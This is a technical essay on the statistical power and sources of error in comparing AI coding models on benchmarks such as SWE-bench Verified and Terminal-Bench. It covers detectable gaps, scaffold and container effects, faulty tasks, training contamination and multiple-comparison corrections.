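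Wang's measurements allow a more realistic split for code models. The next table gives the smallest detectable gap on 500 tasks, in points, with V still at 0.21 for one run. The standard error from data noise is again assumed to be half that from prediction noise for two different models, and a sixth for two versions of one model, so the data variance is 0.042 in the first case and 0.0057 in the second.

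| Runs of each model | Two different models | Two versions of one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 36 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 2.6 | 0.9 |

The two kinds of noise are equal after four runs when comparing different models and after 36 when comparing versions of one model. Beyond that point, even unlimited runs would shrink the detectable gap by only another 29%.

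A set of 500 tasks is too small to detect a two-point gap between two different models, however many runs each model gets. Even with prediction noise averaged away, detecting a two-point gap would take about 820 tasks, and a one-point gap about 3,300. For two versions of one model, 500 tasks can in principle be enough to detect a one-point gap, but only with nearly 300 runs of each version. The figure of 36 runs in the previous section applies only to which model is better on these same 500 tasks.

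### Benchmarks in current use

The table below applies the same assumptions to benchmarks in use in 2026, at a pass rate of 70%. Two of the task counts come from *RealSWE* (2026). That paper rewrites tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro as more realistic requests, and it also describes DeepSWE, a benchmark unrelated to the model DeepSWE-preview. Liu and colleagues give the count for the code part of WorkBuddy Bench. SWE-bench Verified Mini is a subset of SWE-bench Verified that is cheaper to run.

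| Benchmark | Tasks | One run each | Unlimited runs, different models | Unlimited runs, versions of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 18.2 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| WorkBuddy Bench (code) | 80 | 14.4 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 12.1 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| RealSWE-bench | 381 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
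| SWE-Bench Pro (public part) | 731 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| SWE-bench (full test set) | 2,294 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

With one run per model, none of these benchmarks can reliably detect a two-point gap. Wang reports that Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks, so the smallest gap it can detect is more than 12.8 points. The smallest detectable gaps are about 9% larger at a pass rate of 50% and about a third smaller at 90%. They would also be larger for a claim about new repositories, because tasks from the same repository are not independent.

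In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) simulated comparisons using the disagreements they observed between real agents. Their results provide a check on the one-run column. On 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified Mini, the smallest detectable gap was 20.7 points, close to the 20.2 that Wang's rule gives at a pass rate of 50%. On 307 problems from USACO, a programming olympiad, it was 6.6 points, while the rule gives at most 8.0. But on 45 tasks from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, it was 24.9 points, while the rule gives at most 20.9. The table therefore understates the smallest detectable gap for agents that disagree unusually often.

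Large differences can go undetected on benchmarks this small. The top agent on the 48 tasks solved seven more tasks than an agent that cost $34.16 to run, compared with $170.78 for the top agent. This lead of 14.6 percentage points was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

### What low power does to published results

Low power also distorts significant results. Suppose B is truly one point better than A, both score around 70, and each attempts 500 tasks once. The standard error is 2.05 points, so only an observed gap of at least 4.0 points can be significant. Any significant result therefore overstates the true gap at least fourfold.

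If 1,000 labs ran this comparison, about 78 would get a significant result, with B ahead in about 71 and A ahead in seven. The average size of these significant gaps would be 4.9 points. The table shows how these figures change with the true gap.

| True gap | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant gaps | Share with the wrong model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8% | 4.9 points | 9% |
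| 2 points | 16% | 5.1 | 1% |
| 4 points | 50% | 5.6 | almost none |
| 5.7 points | 80% | 6.5 | almost none |

Statistically significant gaps average about five points whether the true gap is one point or four, so a reader who sees only a significant five-point lead learns little about the true gap. A lab that took the 4.9-point lead at face value would also overestimate its chance of confirming the lead on 500 new tasks. It would expect to succeed about two times in three, but the chance is 7% if the true gap is one point.

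*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes the same chain of events in medicine. It cites Gelman and Carlin's simulation of a study with 6% power, in which significant results exaggerated the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and 24% had the wrong sign.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) showed how common low power was in language processing. It estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons it collected on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests, had at least 80% power. On MRPC, one of the GLUE tests, the smallest detectable gap was 1.62 points, while papers that claimed a new record reported an average gain of 0.63. For machine translation, it estimated that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point. That figure probably does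 not apply to code, where test sets such as Hearthstone's, with 66 snippets, are far smaller.

Card and colleagues also work through a 500-item test in which the true gap is two points and the models disagree on 10% of items. The test's power is about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the gap by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, the power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1. 500 items would also be enough if the models disagreed on only 2.5% of them, so two versions of the same model can be easier to compare even without repeated runs.

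More recent work also finds exaggeration on code leaderboards, caused by ranking rather than by a significance threshold. The model in first place was likely lucky with this set of tasks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this effect by drawing smaller sets of tasks, ranking the models again on each, and checking how far the winner's score on the draw exceeds its score on all the tasks. Scaled to the full benchmark, their estimate of the inflation for the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified is 0.9 points. In 2025 the top score there rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it would take about 2,000 tasks.

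### Whether a few very hard tasks can replace many ordinary ones

Some newer benchmarks have few tasks, but each takes an agent a long time. The case for them is that nobody solves such a task by guessing, so each success is stronger evidence. Wang accepts this in the extreme case, saying that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem.

By the sample-size formula, the argument works when the gap between models widens enough to make up for having fewer tasks. If V stays the same, a benchmark with a tenth of the tasks needs a gap about 3.2 times as wide. Hard tasks can widen the gap that much. Suppose two models score 70 and 72 on ordinary tasks, where detecting the difference would take about 4,100 tasks. If they score 10 and 30 on hard tasks, about 60 are enough, even if the two models' successes are unrelated.

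Wang replies that very hard tasks usually don't behave this way. If the chance of success is close to zero, both models will probably fail and the evaluator learns nothing. Once models solve some of the tasks, the tasks are no longer exceptional, and the usual chance error returns. A gap between two models has to be large enough to distinguish from that error, however hard the tasks are.

Liu and colleagues found that the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified all fail 51 of its tasks and all solve another 285, so only the remaining 164 can produce differences in their scores. Between two leading systems, the stronger one typically solves 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solves.

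More tasks of the same kind would therefore help very little. Liu and colleagues calculate that the benchmark would need about 26,000 tasks for the observed gap between a typical pair of adjacent top models to become significant. About 900 would be enough if the two models disagreed on 11% of tasks and one of them won 60% of those disagreements. Reaching 80% power would take about twice as many tasks in both cases. New tasks are useful if the disagreements they produce mostly favor one model, which harder tasks won't necessarily do.

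A single hard task can still provide good evidence that one model is better than another at that task. Suppose A fails it 100 times and B solves it on its only attempt. If both were equally likely to succeed, the one success in 101 attempts would have a 1 in 101 chance of being B's. But the result provides almost no evidence about whether B would lead by a point on a benchmark.

Wang also compares hard benchmarks with job interviews, where a few difficult problems can be very informative because the interviewer sees how the candidate works. A benchmark usually records only whether the model passed, even after hours of work. Wang suggests that smaller and harder benchmarks will need to get more information from each attempt.

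### The cost of tasks and the cost of runs

If new tasks cost nothing to prepare, adding tasks is always at least as good a use of money as adding runs, because a new task reduces both kinds of noise. The difference is small at first. Starting from 500 tasks with one run each, doubling the tasks lowers the detectable gap from 5.7 points to 4.1, while doubling the runs lowers it to 4.4 when comparing different models and 4.1 when comparing versions of one model. With ten times the original number of attempts, adding tasks lowers the gap to 1.8 points, while adding runs lowers it to 3.0 for different models and 2.0 for versions of one model.

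Good tasks are expensive, however. According to *RealSWE*, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks to produce the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Let c be the cost of preparing one task and a the cost of one attempt at it by both models. For a fixed budget, the lowest standard error comes from

```
runs of each model = √[ (c / a) × (prediction variance / data variance) ]
```

with a minimum of one run. The variance ratio is 4 for two different models and 36 for two versions of one model, under the assumptions above.

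Srinivasan and Menzies put the cost of running 34 agents on 48 tasks at $5,400, or about $3.31 per attempt. At that price, one run of two models on 500 tasks costs about $3,300. Detecting a one-point gap between two versions of a model would take nearly 300 such runs and cost almost a million dollars. The 20 tasks that agents solved least often cost more, averaging $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty.

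If preparing a new task costs $165, or 25 times as much as one attempt by both models, the best number of runs per task is ten for comparing two different models and 30 for two versions of one model. But a task needs preparing only once, while each new model needs its own runs. If 50 comparisons share the cost of the new tasks, the best number falls to one or two runs for different models and about four for versions of the same model. A lab that wants to settle a single comparison should therefore rely more on repeated runs, while the makers of a public benchmark should spend more on new tasks.

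## Gaps produced by the test setup

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment in which the same Claude model scored six points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one test setup than in another, with a p-value below 0.01. Both setups used the same scaffold and the same 89 tasks. They differed only in the containers, the isolated environments in which the model works on each task. One setup strictly limited the containers' memory and processing power, and the other set no limits. The significance test correctly showed that the gap was unlikely to be due to chance, but a p-value doesn't identify the cause of a gap, which in this case was the container limits and not the quality of the model.

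Random error changes from one repetition to the next and averages out as the data grow. A difference in setup causes systematic error, which pushes the gap in the same direction every time. If the bias is the size of that push and SE is the standard error of the gap, then

```
typical total error = √( bias² + SE² )
```

Suppose models A and B are equally good, but B's test setup adds two points to its score. With one run each on 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2.05 points, the total error is 2.9, and B's lead is significant about 16% of the time. With 36 runs each on the same tasks, the standard error falls to 0.35 points, but the two-point bias remains, so the total error is still 2.0 and B's false lead is almost always significant.

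Running both models in the same setup removes the error only if the setup affects them equally. If extra memory adds two points to A's score and six to B's, B's lead is four points larger with the extra memory than without it, and neither result is obviously correct.

### Anthropic's memory experiment

Anthropic's engineers began the experiment because their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing from container errors mostly unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software has two settings for this, a guaranteed amount and a limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended value, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's hosting provider let containers temporarily use more.

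They then tried six settings, from strict enforcement (1×) to no limit, with everything else unchanged.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1×, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Up to 3× | 2.1% | just under 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to 3×, the extra memory prevented crashes but hardly raised the success rate, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond 3×, the success rate rose by almost 4 points, while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than half of that rise would still have come from attempts that would not have crashed. With more memory, the model could use heavier methods, such as installing large packages or running demanding test suites.

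One task, `bn-fit-modify`, involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some code generation models start by installing the standard Python data science packages, and under a tight memory limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected. A tight limit therefore favors models that use few resources, while a generous one helps models that make good use of whatever is available.

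Anthropic concludes that resources up to about 3× make the test more stable without making it easier. That is plausible, but a p-value of 0.40 doesn't establish it. With that p-value, an increase of 1.9 points implies a standard error of about 2.3 points and a 95% interval from roughly −2.5 to 6.3, so the data are compatible with either no effect or a large one.

Anthropic also varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with 10 attempts at each. Scores rose steadily with memory and were 1.54 points higher at 5× than at 1×. Anthropic expected a smaller effect because these tasks need fewer resources. It reported no p-value for the difference. If the model solved about 70% of the problems, the standard error is about 1 point by Wang's rule, so the result suggests that memory affects SWE-bench scores but is not strong evidence that it does.

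### What the three-point rule rests on

Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard differences below three points until the setups are documented and matched. It bases this on a spread of just under two points across moderate resource settings, plus one or two points of chance error. The three-point cutoff is a sensible rule of thumb rather than a calculated threshold.

This reasoning assumes enough data to make the chance error small. At a pass rate of 60%, a simple binomial interval of two points to either side requires about 2,300 attempts, or 26 runs of all 89 tasks. With five runs, the interval extends 4.6 points to either side, so a three-point lead on Terminal-Bench 2.0 would be doubtful even if both models had used identical containers.

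The rule may be too strict when models differ only in the memory they were given and the tasks need few computing resources, as on SWE-bench. It is too lenient when the models also used different scaffolds or time limits, since either can change a score by much more than three points. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several of its own models but varied in size. It did not rigorously test other companies' models.

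### Scaffolds

The choice of scaffold often has the largest effect on scores. Epoch AI reports an effect of up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking and up to 11% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified. *Position* (2026) cites practitioners' reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on the same benchmark differs by 4 to 10 points between standard and custom scaffolds.

The test setup can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compares scores from the Terminus-2 scaffold with scores from OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, and with the developers' published results. Terminus-2 is a plain scaffold that gives a model only a command line.

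| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Published by developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | | 53.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in Terminus-2, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points in the published results. On 731 tasks, Wang's rule gives a standard error of about 1.8 points for one run of each model, so both leads would be statistically significant even though they favor different models.

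The scaffold affects some models' scores more than others. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro with 642 tasks. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but by 7.5 for Inkling. Between these two scaffolds, Inkling solved 66 tasks only in the better one and 18 only in the worse one (p < 0.001). GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored at least 95% in every scaffold, so their scores had little room to differ.

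Small studies often can't detect scaffold effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks and found gaps of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. Most were not significant, but with 50 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, the smallest detectable gap is about 20 points. Token use differed much more clearly, with one scaffold using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

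Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in more than one scaffold. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, switching from a general scaffold to a specialized one raised some models' scores and lowered others. Model rankings changed substantially on most benchmarks but stayed largely the same on SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks.

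Evaluators can run every model in the same simple scaffold, which Epoch AI considers usually sufficient for comparing models. But a shared scaffold can favor some models over others, as the low scores of OpenAI's models in Terminus-2 show. Evaluators can instead run each model in the scaffold that suits it best. This is closer to how people use the models, but the scaffold may then account for part of any lead, and developers may tune it to the benchmark. A claim that B is the better *model* needs a comparison in a shared scaffold, ideally repeated in several scaffolds. Comparing each model in its best scaffold is more useful to a customer choosing between two finished products.

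### Prompts and access to the model

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested five older OpenAI models with 27 prompt formats on HumanEval+, which has the same 164 tasks as HumanEval but many more tests. Scores with the best and worst formats differed by 6.1 points for GPT-4.1 and by 31.7 points for o3-mini.

The smaller figure may be entirely noise, because each model answered each task only once per format. If answers vary as much between formats as they usually do between runs, the best and worst of 27 equally good formats would differ by about 7 points for a model that scores near 89. Chance cannot explain the 31.7-point gap for o3-mini, which did worst with the baseline prompt.

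The prompt seems to matter less for current reasoning models on simple benchmarks. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with the open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not significant.

How a test connects to the model can also affect the score. OpenAI reports that using its newer API improved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. For open-weight models, Epoch AI found that some hosting companies returned empty answers or cut answers off below the advertised length, and its test counted API errors as failures. Newly released models had more of these problems, so a launch-day comparison can put the new model at a disadvantage.

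### Time, steps and tokens

A benchmark with a time limit measures speed as well as ability. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) found that more than half of all failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 timed out. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI, although the two scaffolds ran different models.

At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower and ran out of time on more tasks.

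Gains from a change in test setup can come from very few tasks. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) removed the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which raised pass rates by 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so five tasks are worth 5.6 points.

Time limits also make the score depend on how quickly a server returns tokens. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but did not measure the effect. It suggests running a benchmark at several times and on several days. Doing so would average out the variation, but not a difference between two companies' typical speeds.

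A time limit does less harm if the benchmark grades unfinished work. Dan and colleagues stop an agent after about 50 minutes and test whatever code it has written. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached that limit on 78 tasks and still passed 65 of them, so the limit lowered its score by at most 13 tasks, or 2 points.

Limits on the number of steps have similar effects. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 39.6 on writing methods for the Django framework with a limit of 10 steps and 63.5 with a limit of 75. Without a scaffold, it scored 66.6.

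An equal token budget isn't necessarily fair either, because some scaffolds use more tokens for the same work. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million, regardless of scaffold, and cautions that this may have been too little for Claude Code and Codex. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI set its limits high enough that models hit them only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop.

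Evaluators also choose how much reasoning a model does. *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* notes that the headline results of Senior SWE-Bench, a recent coding benchmark, used the "max" effort setting for Anthropic's models and "xhigh" for OpenAI's. The scores there included 25.0% and 24.4%, a gap that would mean little even if the effort settings had matched.

### Tasks left out of a run

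Two scores on SWE-bench Verified may not cover the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Epoch AI uses 484, usually because the other tasks did not run reliably. The effect on the score is

```
change = share left out × (score on tasks kept − score on tasks left out)
```

Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks, or 3.2% of the total. This can raise a model's score by at most 3.2 points, and only if the model would solve every remaining task and none of the 16. The actual effect is probably tiny. Without those tasks, GPT-5 mini's score on another group's leaderboard would drop from 59.9 to 59.8. OpenAI leaves out 23 tasks, which would raise a model's score by a full point only if it scored about 22 points lower on them than on the rest.

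This is one of the least worrying differences in setup. If both developers publish task-by-task results, a reader can remove it completely by comparing the models only on the tasks that both attempted.

### Faulty tasks and tests

If two models fail every broken task, those tasks shrink the gap between their scores. With 30% of tasks broken, a two-point lead on sound tasks would shrink to 1.4 points on the whole benchmark. The order of the models stays the same in this case, but faults that affect one model more than the other can change it.

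In SWE-Bench Pro, for example, the original grading program failed if a model had edited certain supporting test files, even when its code was correct. Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 attempts this way. A model that left those files alone would have had an advantage unrelated to the quality of its solutions.

Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 to make version 2.1. Some instructions did not match the tests, some tasks relied on outside software that had since changed, and others had too little memory or time. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both versions. The rankings were very similar (rank correlation 0.958), but some combinations moved by up to three places. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, about 12 points, while the two weakest combinations scored lower on version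 2.1.

Five of the 28 repaired tasks accounted for about 63% of that group's total change in pass rates. Models solved each of the five at most 15% of the time before the repair and more than half the time afterward, because the old tests rejected valid solutions. Stronger models gained more because most of the repaired tasks were hard. The old version therefore understated the gap between strong and weak models, and leads of a few points between strong models depended on the benchmark version.

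OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently and found 59.4% of them flawed. Such tasks are more likely to be faulty, so this figure isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions the task description didn't mention. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three.

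Epoch AI had earlier examined 40 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve and judged 14 (35%) invalid. From this it estimated that invalid tasks among those unsolved make up about 6% of the benchmark. OpenAI's audit found 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Auditors evidently disagree about which tasks are unfair and which are merely hard.

Models can sometimes pass flawed tasks. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard that runs every model in the same scaffold. If that run covered all 500 tasks, the model failed 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. It may have guessed the unstated requirements or seen the original fixes in training.

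OpenAI used two methods to check the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. AI agents with human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a panel of engineers judged 34.1% broken. They disagreed most about tests that miss part of the requested change, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Such tests raise scores, while overly strict ones lower them, so readers can't tell from the share of broken tasks alone whether scores are too high or too low.

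Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of these tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the total. Of the repairs, 223 changed only the grading files, so 66% is not the share of tasks with wrong answers. When they repaired a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original wrote a solution from the new text, and they kept the repair only if that solution passed the tests.

Weak tests can also change a ranking. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. The stricter tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 entries, and every entry changed rank. The median gap between neighboring entries on that leaderboard is a single task, so even a small change in score can change an entry's rank.

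Newer benchmarks have faults too. *TestJack* (2026) classifies the instructions for 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks as underspecified. On Senior SWE-Bench, a language model grades part of the work, and *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* found that regrading the same solution reversed the official verdict 23% of the time. Averaging several gradings would reduce that random error, but the results would still depend on which model does the grading. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader cut the number of accepted solutions by more than half.

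### Test problems seen in training

A model that saw a benchmark's problems during training has an advantage it would not have on new problems of the same kind. OpenAI showed that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce fixes or exact details from some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included the Django release in which that parameter appeared.

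Companies train on different data, so there is no reason to expect two models to have seen the same test problems and remembered them equally well. Much of the advantage from having seen the problems may therefore remain in the gap between their scores. OpenAI does not estimate how many points this advantage is worth for any model, so readers can't subtract it from the gap. More runs on the same tasks only measure the biased gap more precisely. Tasks written after both models finished training are a better check.

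### Which scores remain comparable across versions

Terminal-Bench 4.0 reduced several of these errors. Its maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare time, memory and processing power, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two with public solutions and two that models refused to attempt.

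Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its maximum output length, and the maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer output. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Buchanan and colleagues prefer not to base resource limits on any particular set of models, so for version 2.1 they set the limits to at least 1.5 times what a known correct solution and the tests needed to run. These limits depend less on today's models, but they still put slow models at a disadvantage.

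Terminal-Bench now uses a version number with three parts, which shows what must happen to older results.

| Part that changes | Typical change | Older results |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | New tasks, instructions, tools or resource limits | Run the models again |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | Corrected tests or grading | Grade the saved work again |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation or other changes that don't affect the agent or the grading | Keep the scores |

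Scores are directly comparable if the first two parts of the version number match. If only the second part differs, they become comparable after regrading, which is possible because the benchmark has saved each agent's finished work since version 3.0. If the first part differs, the models must be rerun. Older releases did not follow this rule. Version 2.1 changed instructions and resource limits, which would now make it a new major version, so scores from 2.0 and 2.1 should not be compared.

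Gaps between models, like their scores, don't carry over between major versions of a benchmark. According to Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, and its lead over Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. Grok 4.5 led GPT-5.6 Terra by 0.9 points on version 2.1 but trailed it by 3.0 points on version 3.0.

An evaluator's own software also needs a version number. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly although the benchmark had not changed. Epoch AI reran key models and now leaves results from before the upgrade out of its main chart.

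## Comparing many models or many benchmarks

A test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of finding a significant gap between two equally good models, but a leaderboard of ten models has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs to compare. If all ten models were equally good, 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 pairs would show a significant gap on average. These false leads tend to cluster, because a model that scores high by chance can lead up to nine others at once. The chance of at least one false lead is therefore about 63%, rather than the 90% it would be if the 45 tests were independent.

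### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Two common alternatives, Holm's and Benjamini-Hochberg's, are less strict. Both sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and give the k-th one its own limit:

```
Holm:                0.05 / (m − k + 1)
Benjamini-Hochberg:  0.05 × k / m
```

Holm's procedure starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one above its limit. Benjamini-Hochberg finds the largest p-value within its limit and treats that result and every one with a smaller p-value as significant.

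Suppose models A, B, C and D score 76.0, 74.4, 71.4 and 70.8 on 500 tasks, and the paired standard error is 1.5 points for every pair.

| Pair | Gap | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 5.2 | 0.0005 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| A and C | 4.6 | 0.0022 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| B and D | 3.6 | 0.0164 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| B and C | 3.0 | 0.0455 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
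| A and B | 1.6 | 0.29 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| C and D | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Four gaps are significant without a correction, three with Benjamini-Hochberg and two with Holm.

Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg control different error rates, as *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) explains. Holm limits the chance of any false lead in the table to 5%, while Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of false leads among the significant ones, which is a weaker guarantee. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a study of methods for auditing language models, planted known effects in its data to compare the corrections. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects than Holm, but a much smaller share of its findings were real. Holm's results were almost the same as Bonferroni's.

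The choice of correction can also matter in tests of coding agents. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents try to improve existing AI agents in 25 runs and compared each result with its starting version case by case. Without a correction, five of the 25 differences were significant, three of them gains and two losses. When applied to the published win and loss counts, Holm keeps only the three gains, while Benjamini-Hochberg keeps all five differences.

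Software often reports adjusted p-values, multiplying each p-value instead of lowering its significance threshold. Chandrahas compared nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and applied Holm's correction to all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant. These gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points, but all three had the same adjusted p-value, 0.065, because Holm's method goes from the smallest p-value to the largest and raises any adjusted value that would be lower than the one before it. Adjusted p-values are therefore a poor guide to how the evidence for one pair compares with that for another.

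*An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”* (García and Herrera, 2008) recommends more powerful corrections for comparing all pairs. Some of these take into account which pairs can be equal at the same time. If A and D differ, at most three of the six pairs can still be equal, so the next limit can be 0.05 / 3 instead of 0.05 / 5. In the example, this makes the gap between B and D significant with the same 5% guarantee as Holm.

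### What a correction costs

The set of tests that share a correction is called a family, and larger families need more data. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for all 45 pairs of ten models multiplies the number of tasks needed by 2.14. With one run per model on 500 tasks, the correction raises the smallest detectable gap from 5.7 points to 8.4. Testing only the nine gaps between models adjacent in the ranking lowers the factor to 1.66 and the smallest detectable gap to 7.4 points.

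Kotawala chooses the family of tests before looking at any p-values. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of code editing, groups its main tests by outcome, with one family for all seven models.

Public leaderboards have no final list of tests, since each new model adds comparisons with all the existing ones. If people can keep checking until a gap becomes significant, an ordinary test no longer has a 5% error rate. Kotawala tried a stricter test that stays valid under constant checking, but it needed roughly twice as many questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, a 1.9-point lead with an ordinary p-value of 0.00006 was not significant under the stricter test.

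### Reporting groups instead of ranks

One way to show which models are distinguishable is to give each model one or more letters. Two models that share a letter do not differ significantly. With Holm's correction, the four models look like this:

| Model | Score | Group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 76.0 | a |
| B | 74.4 | a, b |
| C | 71.4 | b |
| D | 70.8 | b |

B is in both groups because it is not significantly different from any other model, even though A is significantly better than C and D.

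Letters become hard to read on a long leaderboard, so Liu and colleagues use tiers. They go down the ranking, compare each entry with the top entry of the current tier, and start a new tier at the first significant difference. The top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified form tiers of 8, 12 and 10, or of 19 and 11 with Holm's correction. Tier boundaries can be misleading, because no two neighboring entries in the top thirty differ significantly, even when they are in different tiers.

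Xu and colleagues also use their repeated draws of smaller task sets to estimate each entry's plausible range of ranks. In draws of 268 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed entry came first 26.4% of the time. The leaders' ranks fell between 1 and 6 in at least 80% of draws. These ranges are probably wider than new sets of 500 tasks would give, because each draw has about half as many tasks.

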